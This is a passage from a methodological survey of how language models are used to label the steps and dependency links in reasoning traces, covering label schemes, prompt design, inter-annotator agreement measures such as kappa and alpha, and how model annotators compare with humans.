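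In this trace, sentences that announce a check received four different labels. "Let me check that" was labelled Uncertainty management, "Let's try that approach to cross-verify" was labelled Plan generation, and a sentence beginning "Now, let's check" was labelled Fact retrieval. Only one of the trace's 74 sentences was labelled Self checking, so a researcher who used that label to find checks would miss the others. The study's other 19 traces may look different.

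The prompt may have contributed to this. Its definition of Uncertainty management includes re-evaluating, which overlaps with verifying earlier steps. In the prompt's numbered example, sentence 24 "plugs in a final answer to verify correctness", but sentence 24 has the label Uncertainty management in the sample output. This is the only check in the prompt's examples, and by the prompt's definitions it should be Self checking. Bogdan and colleagues didn't test whether the example affected GPT-4o's choices.

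*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* is a clearer case of labelling by role. Lee and colleagues describe its scheme as dividing a trace into four stages: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, reconsidering it (often several times) and deciding on the answer. Every paragraph takes the label of its stage, so a quick check during the first solution gets no label of its own.

Role labels suit a researcher who wants to know how much of a trace consists of checking. Content labels are better for finding statements that could be wrong, but a scheme with only content labels needs another way to record that a calculation was part of a check.

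### Relation labels

ReasoningFlow links segments to one another and gives each link one of 14 relation labels. Every link runs from an earlier segment to a later one, so the links never form a loop.

| What the link records | Relation labels |
|---|---|
| How a step follows from earlier ones | **infer**: premise to result; **execute**: plan to the step that carries it out; **restate**: original to repetition; **elaborate-fact**: general fact to a more specific one; **exemplify**: idea to an example of it |
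| What a plan is for | **proceed**: the content that motivates a plan to the plan; **verify**: a step to the plan that begins a check of it; **decompose**: broad plan to a finer one; **backtrack**: plan to an alternative |
| What a comment refers to | **positive**, **negative**, **uncertain**: a step to a comment that affirms it, rejects or doubts it, or expresses uncertainty or confusion |
| Whether two statements agree | **support**: a statement to a separately derived one with the same content; **attack**: a statement to one that contradicts or corrects it |

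For the example trace, the main links could be:

| From | To | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| the problem | We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. | restate |
| the problem | 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | infer |
| 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | but I should double-check. | verify |
| but I should double-check. | 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. | execute |
| 6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54. | So 8 is right. | infer |
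| 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | So 8 is right. | positive or support |
| 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, | The answer is 8. | support |

No segment has a checking label, but a program can still find the check by looking for a *verify* link and following the *execute* and *infer* links from there. The multiplication keeps its content label, and the links show its role.

Lee and colleagues combine two segment labels and the relation between them to find other behaviours that the segment label alone would not distinguish. An Assumption with an *attack* link to a Reasoning segment indicates proof by contradiction, where the model assumes something to refute it. An Assumption with a *proceed* link to another Assumption usually means the model is working through possible cases. They found 161 instances of the first pattern and 2,514 of the second, which together covered 41.9% of all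 Assumption segments.

The links into a segment should supply everything needed to judge whether it is correct and nothing more, so the annotator has to leave out passages that are merely on the same subject. If a premise appears several times, under the guide the annotator links only from the original, so the calculation in the example links to the problem and not to the sentence that restates it.

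Bogdan and colleagues also ask GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on, but they don't ask for the type of dependence. Their instructions partly conflict. GPT-4o was told to be "precise and conservative" about marking dependencies, but also "as comprehensive as possible", and to make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. An annotator following the last instruction may add a link just to complete the path. In ReasoningFlow, by contrast, the annotator may return an empty list for a segment that depends on nothing earlier.

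### What goes into a labelling call

A labelling call is a single request to the annotator model. The invented prompt below is for labelling the third sentence of the example trace. It follows the design that Li and colleagues describe, but not their wording.

```
TASK
Give the sentence one of the eight labels and justify your choice.

GUIDEBOOK
Implement: carries out the chosen approach.
   Example: "Substituting x = 3 gives 2x + 1 = 7."
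Verify: checks whether an earlier result is correct.
   Example: "Put x = 3 back in: 2(3) + 1 = 7, as required."
(six more labels)

TEXT SO FAR
"We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50."  Read
"50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, but I should double-check."  Implement

SENTENCE TO LABEL
"6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54."

OUTPUT
{"justification": "...", "label": "..."}
```

**Guidebook and examples.** Venhoff and colleagues gave their annotator one line per label. Bogdan and colleagues did much the same, with no example sentences in their prompt. Lee and colleagues divided most of their labels into subtypes, such as plans that begin a check and plans that only introduce the next line, and supplied about two examples for each. Their human annotators and models used the same examples. The human annotators had first labelled traces separately and discussed their disagreements, and the results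 went into the models' guidelines and examples.

The annotator needs the earlier sentences to recognise the multiplication as a check, but later text can also help. In ReasoningFlow, a step that proposes an answer is often followed by a plan to verify it, so the plan is evidence that the step is a Conclusion. An annotator can use this evidence only if it also receives the text after the step.

Li and colleagues also show the annotator the labels it has already assigned. This should help it label similar sentences consistently, but it can also spread mistakes. If the annotator wrongly labels the start of a check as Implement, it may give the rest of the check the same label. In the invented prompt, the earlier label even hides the announcement of the check.

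Li and colleagues ask the model to give a reason for every label, to make the labels more reliable. The other three groups don't ask for one in their prompts. A language model writes from left to right, so a justification can influence the label only if it comes first. If it comes afterwards, it can still help a person reviewing the labels, but it may be a defence of a choice the model has already made.

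Bogdan et al. and Lee et al. number the segments and ask the annotator to return a label for each number in a machine-readable format. The annotator then doesn't have to copy the trace, as it does when it inserts tags into the text. A program can also compare the returned numbers with the original list to find any that are missing.

### One segment per call or the whole trace

Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o each whole trace, which averaged 144 sentences, and asked for every label and dependency in one response. Lee and colleagues also label all of a trace's segments in one call. After preliminary tests, they chose this over labelling each segment independently. A single call lets the annotator see what comes before and after each segment, and it avoids sending the same text repeatedly.

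When a model labels all the segments in one call, the output is long and repetitive, and the model can easily skip a segment. Lee and colleagues seem to have expected this, since they tell the model twice in their prompt not to miss any. Labelling one segment per call makes an omission obvious, but every call then has to include the guidebook and the surrounding text.

For the links, they did work one segment at a time. A trace with 455 segments, the average for QwQ-32B on AIME problems, has more than 100,000 pairs of segments that could be linked. At the average of 1.3 to 2.0 links per segment that they report, only about 600 to 900 of those pairs would have a link. They considered three ways to find them:

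- A single call for the whole graph would need a very long output.
- A separate call for each pair would mean over 100,000 calls.
- One call per segment, asking which earlier segments it depends on and how, takes about 455 calls with short outputs.

They chose one call per segment as the best balance between quality and computation.

### One label or several, and sentences that fit none

Venhoff et al. and Lee et al. split sentences that have two functions, so one label per segment is enough. Li et al. keep sentences whole and also allow only one label for each.

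The prompt used by Bogdan and colleagues allows "one or more labels" for each sentence, so GPT-4o could record more than one function. However, the paper describes the result as one category per sentence, and the trace it prints has exactly one label for each. It gives no rule for choosing a label when GPT-4o returned several. If sentences keep all their labels, the shares of the different labels can add up to more than 100%. If a program keeps only the first label, the shares depend on the order in which GPT-4o lists them.

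All four groups restrict the annotator to a fixed list of labels. If annotators could make up their own, one might write "double-checking" and another "sanity check", and somebody would have to merge the two before counting. But a fixed list may force the annotator to give a sentence a label that doesn't fit.

Venhoff and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only their six labels, none of which is for planning. In the annotated examples they print, sentences that announce a next step have several different labels. "Let me calculate that", well into a probability problem, is labeled Initializing. "Let me analyze each part separately" is part of a Deduction segment, and a remark ending "but maybe I should compute it step by step" is labeled Uncertainty estimation.

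This makes some of their comparisons harder to interpret. They report that reasoning models and ordinary models devote similar shares of their responses to initializing, but in practice that label covers some planning as well as first thoughts. Their steering experiments included uncertainty estimation but left out initializing and deduction, so those results don't depend on the latter two labels.

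A label for leftovers reduces the number of sentences forced into categories they don't fit. Bogdan and colleagues used "unknown" for sentences that fit no other label or are purely stylistic. ReasoningFlow puts filler such as "I got this problem here" under Reflection, where it inflates the count of genuine comments unless someone separates it out. An "unknown" label also shows how much of the text the scheme fails to cover.

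### Two repairs in ReasoningFlow

By definition, every trace in ReasoningFlow contains at least one Conclusion, but the annotator sometimes labeled none, even when the prompt required one. Lee and colleagues don't explain why, though Reasoning often fits a concluding segment just as well. For example, "50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8" is both a calculation and the answer to the question.

They therefore took Conclusion off the list. The annotator first labels every segment with the remaining labels. It then gets a second prompt with a definition and examples of Conclusion, and picks which segments to relabel as Conclusion. In the example trace, the first pass might label the calculation Reasoning and "The answer is 8" Restatement, and the second pass should change both to Conclusion. The annotator no longer has to choose between Conclusion and Reasoning while labelling hundreds of other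 segments.

Lee and colleagues write that this ensures at least one Conclusion in every trace. But the second prompt calls for a list, which a model could return empty, so the guarantee also depends on the model's response or on a further check by a program. And if the source model ran out of space before reaching an answer, the annotator should not find a Conclusion.

The other repair restricts the links between segments, because many combinations of segment and relation make no sense. For instance, a *positive* link has to end at a comment, so it can only lead to a Reflection segment. When the program prompts for the links into a segment, it includes only the relations that the segment's label permits, which also shortens the list.

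Restricting the relations also makes the links depend on the labels. If the annotator had labelled "So 8 is right" as Reasoning, *positive* would no longer be available for it, and a later count of favourable comments would miss it. When the human annotators disagreed about a relation, they had commonly already disagreed about a segment's label. The restriction makes the segment labels and relation labels consistent with each other, but both can still be wrong.

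### Rules for close pairs

Annotator models mostly confuse labels that are close in meaning. When Li and colleagues compared four models with human annotators, all four tended to mistake Analyze for Implement and Verify for Implement. A rule for telling two labels apart is more useful than separate definitions, which are often not enough to prevent this confusion. The questions below restate the distinctions from Li and colleagues and the ReasoningFlow guide as rules of this kind.

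| Close pair | Question | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze or Implement | Does it work out how the problem is structured, or carry out a chosen method? | Concepts point to Analyze; symbols and concrete values point to Implement |
| Plan or Explore | Does it commit to an approach? | "Calculate" suggests Plan; "maybe" suggests Explore |
| Verify or Monitor | Does it judge a particular result, or the state of the work? | "Wrong" suggests Verify; "confusing" suggests Monitor |
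| Fact or Reasoning | Does it use anything from the problem or an earlier step? | If so, it is Reasoning |
| Restatement or Reasoning | Does it add any information? | If so, it is not Restatement |
| Example or Reasoning | Does the case illustrate an idea, or help to solve the problem directly? | A list of cases that solves the problem is Reasoning |
| Reflection or another label | Would the solution still be complete without it? | If not, it is not Reflection |
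| Conclusion or Reasoning | Does the model put it forward as a possible answer? | A result that holds only under an assumption is not a Conclusion |

The words in the first three rows are among those Li and colleagues found most often under each label. They take the differences in vocabulary as evidence that the labels mark distinct kinds of reasoning. But GPT-5 assigned the labels, and it may have relied on these same words. The words are useful hints, but "maybe" can also appear in a firm plan.

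Under the rule for facts, 6×8 = 48 in the example trace is Reasoning because the 8 comes from the earlier calculation. The ReasoningFlow guide classes "2^10 is 1024" as Fact, and 6×8 = 48 could also be a Fact in a trace where neither number had to be calculated first.

The test for Reflection can rule the label out but can't confirm it. "So 8 is right" passes because the check and the answer make sense without it. "But I should double-check" also passes, although it is Planning, since it states what comes next. The guide also warns annotators not to rely on openings such as "I think that" or "Wait", because models often put them in front of ordinary facts.

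Some relation labels are also close in meaning. *Positive* is for a favourable opinion, while *support* is for a separate derivation that reaches the same result. Under the guide, "So 8 is right" is *support*, because the approval rests on a match between the check and the original result. An annotator who goes by the wording would choose *positive*, because the sentence sounds like an opinion.

Some sentences are hard to label even with the rules. Lee and colleagues report that two of their annotators disagreed about a sentence that gives Z as a midpoint and continues "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X". One labelled it Reasoning because its conclusion that the formula applies follows from the position of Z, and the other labelled it Planning because it introduces the next calculation. The label also determines the link to that calculation, which would be *infer*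 after Reasoning and *execute* after Planning.

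## How well the labels agree with human annotators

Two trained annotators gave the midpoint sentence different labels, so a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. To judge a model's labels, researchers need to know how often people agree on the same kind of segment, and how much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

### Kappa, alpha and F1

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label each step in the records of agents, which are reasoning models connected to tools. A step is a paragraph, a list item or a tool call, and gets one of six labels: Understanding, Planning, Reasoning, Tool Use, Verification or Finalization. To test these labels, three people labelled 60 steps without seeing the model's choices. On average, each pair of annotators chose the same label for 63.2% of the steps.

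Some of that agreement is luck. If two annotators each call half of all segments Reasoning, they will both choose Reasoning for a quarter of the segments even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of segments that the first annotator gave the label times the share that the second gave it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

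The three annotators' average kappa was 0.470, and their average raw agreement was 0.632. Solving 0.470 = (0.632 − c) / (1 − c) gives a chance agreement, c, of about 31%. This is approximate because both figures are averages over three pairs of people. If the annotators had used all six labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 17%, so they must have used a few labels much more than the rest.

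As one label becomes more dominant, chance agreement rises and kappa falls. The table below uses invented numbers. In every row, two annotators decide whether each of 100 segments is Verify or something else, and they agree on 90 of them.

| Case | Both say Verify | Both say other | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa | F1 for Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses Verify for half the segments | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
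| Each uses Verify for a tenth | 5 | 85 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| One uses it for a tenth, the other never | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

For a researcher who wants to find the checks, the kappa of 0.44 in the second row describes the agreement better than 90% does, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 segments that at least one of them called Verify. Some researchers regard the drop in kappa as a flaw in the measure, since the annotators disagree no more often than in the first row.

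Zhou and colleagues also had two people judge whether each of 17 kinds of error occurred in an agent's record. They agreed on 86.8% of these judgments, compared with 63.2% for the functional labels. But most errors are absent from most records, so much of this agreement could occur by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.472, almost the same as for the functional labels.

The last column gives F1, the measure used earlier for boundaries, for the Verify label. It does not correct for chance agreement, but it ignores segments that neither annotator labels Verify, so a large number of them cannot inflate the score.

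Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators and a large sample, it is usually close to kappa. It can also handle more than two annotators and missing labels, such as when one of Zhou and colleagues' annotators stopped after 56 of the 60 steps. Fleiss' kappa is another measure for more than two annotators.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for the links between segments. Lee and colleagues measured human agreement on 122,630 pairs of segments. Segments in their data typically have one or two links each, so only 2% or 3% of the pairs are linked. An annotator who drew no links would agree with a careful one on about 97% of the pairs, but the alpha between them would be near zero.

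Some studies report how often a majority of annotators agreed, which is a much easier standard to meet. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), people compared pairs of reasoning traces, and at least two of them gave the same answer for 96.0% of the queries, but alpha was only 0.615. Three people choosing at random among three options would produce at least two matching answers 78% of the time.

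### The studies compared

Zhou and colleagues' study is one of several that compared a model's labels with people's. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to mark passages of traces with eight operations, such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. Seven people took part in the test, with three labelling each passage. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviours that might lead a model to a socially biased answer, such as an unsupported assumption about a group. Its annotators judged whether each behaviour occurred anywhere in a trace, rather than labelling segments.

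Two further studies used very different labelling tasks. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), annotators decided whether a trace was mainly an attempt to solve the problem or reached the conclusion that it was unsolvable. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each chose and labelled passages in the steps of eight agent records. A step could have several labels.

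| Study | Sample | Human–human | Model–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | 100 whole traces, two labels | κ 0.96 | κ 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,067 sentences, eight labels | – | GPT-5: 86.3%, κ 0.83 |
| Lee and colleagues, segments | 1,657 segments, eight labels | α 0.885 | Gemini 3 Flash: α 0.820 |
| Lee and colleagues, links | 122,630 pairs, 14 relations or none | α 0.919 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: α 0.677 |
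| Jeong and colleagues | 84 passages, eight labels | Fleiss' κ 0.666 | GPT-5 and the human majority: 76.2%, κ 0.715 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 60 steps, six labels | 63.2%, κ 0.470 | GPT-5.6 Sol and single people: 76.0%, κ 0.644; and the majority: 90.9%, κ 0.868 |
| Ramineni and colleagues | 100 whole traces, eight yes-or-no labels | κ 0.82 to 1.00 on 12 pilot traces | DeepSeek-V3.2: κ 0.07 to 0.84, depending on the label |
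| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 56 steps, several labels allowed | one annotator | GPT-OSS-120B: κ 0.11 to 0.43 for four groups of labels |

When labeling fixed segments of mathematical and scientific reasoning with a single label each, the leading models agree with human annotators almost as well as trained people agree with each other. Results are much worse when the model also has to decide which passage to label, or which earlier segments a step depends on. Kappas from different rows of the table are hard to compare because the samples differ so much.

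Jeong and colleagues' model matched the human majority on 76.2% of passages, and Zhou and colleagues' model matched individual annotators on 76.0% of steps. The kappas differ more, at 0.715 and 0.644, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which works out at about 17% for Jeong and colleagues and about 33% for Zhou and colleagues. Jeong and colleagues took up to 12 passages for each label, so no label could dominate and chance agreement was low. Balancing the labels is a sensible way to test the rare ones, but the resulting score does not describe a full corpus, where a few common labels make up most of the text.

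Ramineni and colleagues weighted their human-annotated sample so that about 80% of the traces had a wrong final answer. In the corpus they then labelled, the two models that produced the sampled traces answered wrongly less than 10% of the time. The accuracy and F1 reported for repeated doubt, which they call overthinking, imply that the humans and the model both applied that label to more than half of the sampled traces. If overthinking is much rarer in the corpus, a larger share of the model's positive labels there will be wrong, and the kappa of 0.64 for that label will overstate agreement there.

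Jeong and colleagues found 64 matches out of 84, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 84%. Zhou and colleagues found 50 out of 55, which gives about 80% to 96%. These samples are small enough that the annotator in either study could be fairly mediocre or very good.

Li and colleagues' gold set is far larger, at 7,067 sentences, but these come from responses to only nine problems, and sentences from the same trace resemble each other. A trace full of routine algebra, for example, supplies dozens of easy sentences. The margin of error is therefore larger than it would be for independent sentences, where it would be under one percentage point. In their test of error labels, Zhou and colleagues accounted for this kind of similarity by resampling whole problems instead of single decisions, which gives a wider and more accurate interval. Li and colleagues' choice of annotator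 calls for the same caution, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 0.23 percentage points, or about 16 sentences, which is not good evidence that it labels better.

Several of these groups tested the models on the same examples they had used to write the annotation instructions, although test data should play no part in writing them. Lee and colleagues used disagreements over 31 traces to shape their guidelines, then tested the models on the same traces. Zhou and colleagues also used their human labels to adjust the instructions, and they call the labeled steps a calibration sample.

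Agreement between people rose sharply during Ramineni and colleagues' pilot. Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces, and their kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.80. After they revised the definitions and labelled the same traces again, every label they could score had a kappa of 1.00, except overthinking at 0.82. They may have learned to apply the definitions, or just agreed on how to label those 12 traces. They then labelled 100 traces independently and describe their agreement on those as strong, but the kappas they list are from the pilot.

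Lee and colleagues' gold set is also narrow. It contains mathematics, physics and chemistry problems solved by one early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Their corpus also includes traces from five other models and another kind of task, arguing for or against a debatable statement. Only one person checked the argumentation traces, by correcting the model's output.

### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

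In Zhou and colleagues' test, the model agreed with the average person on 76.0% of steps, while the people agreed with each other on only 63.2%. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements that used a similar method, describes agreement between its human annotators as "the upper bound of achievable reliability", but simple arithmetic shows why it is not an upper bound.

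A model that makes fewer labeling mistakes than people do can agree with each person more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose that every step has one best label, that each person finds it 80% of the time, and that annotators make mistakes independently and never choose the same wrong label. Two people then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the steps, while a model that finds the best label 95% of the time agrees with each person on 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. Even a perfect model would agree with each person on only 80% of the steps.

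A majority vote removes many of the individual annotators' mistakes. With three such annotators, at least two would choose the best label about 90% of the time, and the model would match that majority on 95% of those steps. The actual results were close to this. There was a majority for 55 of the 60 steps (92%), and the model matched it on 50 of those 55 (91%).

One unreliable annotator could produce much the same pattern, so the good fit does not prove that the model was right 95% of the time. An unreliable annotator affects two of the three human pairs but only one of the three comparisons with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the three annotators was 67.9%, 76.7% and 83.3%, so the annotators did differ.

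The model might also agree with most annotators because both label steps by their wording, which the guidebook forbids. In the example trace, most annotators might label "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" as Reasoning because it looks like ordinary multiplication, while one careful annotator looks back and recognises a check. The model would then agree with the majority, and the careful annotator would count as unreliable. Agreement figures cannot distinguish this from a model that is right more often than people. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a better reference, such as labels that the annotators settled by discussing the reasons for each choice.

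In two studies of other kinds of text, models also agreed with one person about as well as two people agreed with each other, and with the second person much better. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.450 between two people who labelled types of statement. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.454 with one of them and 0.683 with the other. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) used a panel of models to classify other models' responses. The panel's kappas with two people were 0.550 and 0.822, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.557. With only two people in each comparison, there is no way to tell whether the one the models agreed with more was more accurate or just interpreted the categories as the models did.

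*Auto-Features* (2026) compared a model's labels with people's on descriptions of car features. The model's agreement with people (kappa 0.682) was slightly higher than people's agreement with each other (0.641). *Auto-Features* reasonably concludes only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator. Even that holds only on average, because different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large project, while one model is likely to repeat its mistakes throughout the corpus.

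Whether a model seems to match human performance also depends on who the human annotators are. In Lee and colleagues' study, they were four of the researchers, who had worked on the scheme and knew it well. They reached an alpha of 0.885 on segments, which no model equalled. Zhou and colleagues' annotators worked from six short definitions and agreed much less, and the model did better than they did. The tasks also differed, so these two studies can't show that the choice of annotators explains the results. But when a model beats a low human baseline, unclear definitions or little annotator training are at least as likely to be the reason as an excellent model.

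Scores against the majority human label need one more adjustment before they can be compared. Zhou and colleagues excluded the five steps that had no majority label, while Jeong and colleagues counted their three such passages as mismatches. Counting these cases as mismatches in both studies gives 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.2% for GPT-5, while excluding them gives 90.9% and 79.0%.

Jeong and colleagues also give half a point when GPT-5 disagrees with the majority but matches one of the three people, which raises the total from 64 to 67.5. So in seven of the 20 mismatches, at least one person made the same choice as GPT-5. The other 13, or 15% of all the passages, are stronger evidence of real errors because nobody made the same choice as GPT-5.

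### Which labels annotators confuse

Most of the confusion involves the label for ordinary working, such as Reasoning or Implement. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often labelled facts, reflections and conclusions as Reasoning. The annotator models that Li and colleagues tested also labelled analysis and checks as Implement. In the study of agent behaviour, the human annotator found reasoning in eight of the 56 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 18, though the model also found planning twice as often as the human. All five of GPT-5.6 Sol's disagreements with the human majority involved the boundaries among Reasoning, Planning, Verification and Finalization.

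This is partly because nearly every segment of a solution contains some reasoning or carries out some step, so Reasoning or Implement is rarely an absurd choice, while a more specific label requires the annotator to notice something extra. Lee and colleagues' human annotators also disagreed most often about whether a segment was Reasoning or something else. But the models' errors, unlike the people's, tend to favor the general labels, so a count of checks based on the models' labels is likely to be too low.

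Models find links harder than labels. The best model's alpha fell from 0.820 on segment labels to 0.677 on links, while the humans' rose slightly, from 0.885 to 0.919. Some of the model's link errors follow from its label errors. For example, it confused *negative* links, which should lead to a Reflection, with links that lead to Reasoning. But the model also has to search everything before a segment to find what it depends on, and the single score for links combines missed links with mislabeled ones. The five models that Lee and colleagues tested also differed more on links, where alpha ranged from 0.444 to 0.677, than on labels, where it ranged from 0.741 to 0.820.

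Ramineni and colleagues' results by label show how much an average can hide:

| Label for the whole trace | Kappa | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 0.84 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Group assumption | 0.65 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Overthinking | 0.64 | 0.87 | 83% |
| Meta reflection | 0.64 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Bias acknowledgement | 0.46 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.30 | 0.53 | 64% |
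| Missing logic | 0.18 | 0.42 | 49% |
| Unresolved | 0.07 | 0.19 | 77% |

Group assumption and Bias acknowledgement have the same accuracy, but their kappas are 0.65 and 0.46. For Unresolved, the model agreed with the humans on 77% of traces, but the kappa shows that this was barely better than chance. Ramineni and colleagues dropped the last two labels before analysing their corpus, a sound decision they could make only because they had tested each label separately.

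The most reliable label is for a behaviour that an annotator can point to, such as a remark about what studies have found about a social group. To apply Missing logic, an annotator has to notice that something is absent. None of the 12 pilot traces contained an example of it, so the human annotators could not test its definition before using it. Visibility does not explain the difficulty with Outside topical knowledge, because outside facts also appear in the text. Annotators may find it hard to decide when common knowledge counts as outside knowledge.

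Annotators sometimes disagree because of the labeling scheme itself. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) compares how models handle inferences that are valid in formal logic but sound wrong in ordinary conversation, and the reverse. In a preliminary analysis, people who classified the style of reasoning in the traces often disagreed. The researchers then split the categories into the signals behind them. For reasoning models, people mostly agreed on which signals were present, but not on which single category a trace belonged in. For models without reasoning training, they still disagreed about the signals.

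These two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. If annotators see the same things in a trace, they can record all of them or follow a rule about which takes priority. When a step has several functions, Zhou and colleagues give it whichever label comes first in the order Finalization, Tool Use, Verification, Reasoning, Planning, Understanding. A paragraph that calculates a result and then checks it therefore always counts as Verification. The rule makes the labels more consistent, but the order is a choice, and a different order would produce different totals. If annotators can't agree on what is in the text, a priority rule won't help, and a model's confident label hides the ambiguity.

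In Li and colleagues' gold set, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 86.0% of sentences from reasoning models and 89.3% of sentences from models without reasoning training, so Ozeki and colleagues' result does not mean that reasoning models' traces are always easier to label. The mathematical answers from models without reasoning training are shorter and mostly carry out a method, which leaves the labeler fewer difficult choices than a trace with repeated doubts and revisions.

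### Correcting a model's labels instead of starting afresh

Labelling a long trace from nothing is slow, so some researchers ask people to correct a model's labels instead. This usually makes the model look better. Lee and colleagues used both methods:

| What they compared | F1 for segment labels | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and labels that people made from scratch | 0.865 | 0.646 |
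| Automatic labels and one person's corrected version | 0.909 | 0.869 |

The rise for links is large, and one likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. A reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen another, which is sometimes reasonable because two labels can both be defensible. Agreement with the corrected version therefore measures whether a person finds the model's output acceptable, which is an easier test than whether they would have produced the same output. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that labels made from scratch would probably have agreed less with the model.

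Missing links are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong ones, because a wrong link is visible on the screen while a missing one has to be found among thousands of possible pairs. Every omission the reviewer overlooks counts as agreement. This could explain why F1 rose so much more for links than for labels, since every segment has a visible label to check.

The two rows also come from different traces. The first uses the 31 science and mathematics traces in the gold set, and the second uses 30 traces drawn at random from the corpus, ten from each type of task. If the second set was easier, the model would have scored higher even without anchoring, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rise is due to the method.

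Zhou and colleagues' results point in a different direction. After the 60 steps with hidden labels, they had the same three people label 60 other steps with the model's suggestion visible. The annotators could accept the suggestion or choose another label. If they had simply gone along with the model, their agreement with it should have risen. It fell:

| Measure | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
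|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| Model and one person agree | 76.0% | 67.2% |
| Model matches the human majority | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 73.2% (41 of 56) |

These people were willing to reject the model's suggestions, and did so about a third of the time. But the result does not rule out anchoring. The second set of steps may have been harder, and the agreement might have been even lower without the suggestions. Choosing one of six labels for a short step is also much less work than reviewing every link in a trace, where a tired reviewer has more reason to accept what is already there.

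A direct test of anchoring would compare labels for the same steps with and without suggestions. Each person would see suggestions for a different random half of the steps, and some suggestions would be deliberately wrong. The test would measure anchoring by comparing how often people accepted a wrong label with how often others chose that label without a suggestion.

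## How prompts, category order and the choice of annotator change the labels

Each agreement score in the previous section was measured with a particular prompt, label scheme and annotator model. Changing any of the three changes the labels, and sometimes changes which label is most common. Researchers have measured some of these effects on reasoning traces, but much of the evidence on prompt wording comes from other kinds of text.

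### What a guidebook and examples add

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared four prompts on the 38 DeepSeek-R1 responses that people had labelled. One prompt was bare, one included some labelled examples, one included the guidebook, and one included both. They tried each prompt with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Each model labelled every paragraph as General (work that directly solves the problem), Explore or Verify, and every sentence as one of Schoenfeld's seven episodes. The table shows how often each model's label matched the human label, first for paragraphs and then for sentences.

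| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 44.4% / 59.5% | 46.0% / 59.0% | 38.8% / 47.5% |
| Examples | 55.9% / 60.4% | 64.7% / 62.8% | 53.7% / 50.4% |
| Guidebook | 74.0% / 67.6% | 72.3% / 65.5% | 65.6% / 57.7% |
| Both | 75.7% / 68.1% | 69.7% / 62.6% | 71.4% / 60.9% |

The guidebook raised paragraph accuracy by 26 to 30 percentage points, but sentence accuracy by only 6.5 to 10. With the bare prompt, the models labeled paragraphs less accurately than sentences, even though they had only three paragraph labels to choose from and seven sentence labels. Their paragraph accuracy was not much better than the one-third expected from random guessing. The label names may explain this. "Read" and "Plan" mean roughly what they mean in ordinary English, but "General" could mean almost anything. The models also couldn't tell from the names that a paragraph takes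 the label of its dominant role, so a paragraph full of calculation can count as Verify if it belongs to a long check.

Examples helped less consistently. On their own they improved the results of all three models, and adding them to the guidebook improved those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.9 points lower on sentences with both than with the guidebook alone, a difference of about 90 of the 3,087 sentences. The paper gives a single result for each setting, so a second run might have shown a smaller drop or none.

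The best annotator also depended on the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best when the models had only examples, and GPT-4.1 did best when they had the guidebook. A team that picks its annotator model using a draft prompt may therefore pick the wrong one for the final prompt.

The absolute scores are harder to trust than the differences between prompts. With the guidebook and examples, GPT-4.1 matched 68.1% of all the sentences, but the paper also reports 80.5% for the same model and prompt on a 30% subset used to test smaller classifiers. If both figures are right, GPT-4.1 matched only about 63% of the remaining sentences. A random split would almost never produce a gap that large, and the paper doesn't explain it. The subset may have contained easier responses, or the two tests may have differed in some unreported way. The 12-point difference between the two reported figures is larger than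 the guidebook's whole effect on GPT-4.1's sentence labels.

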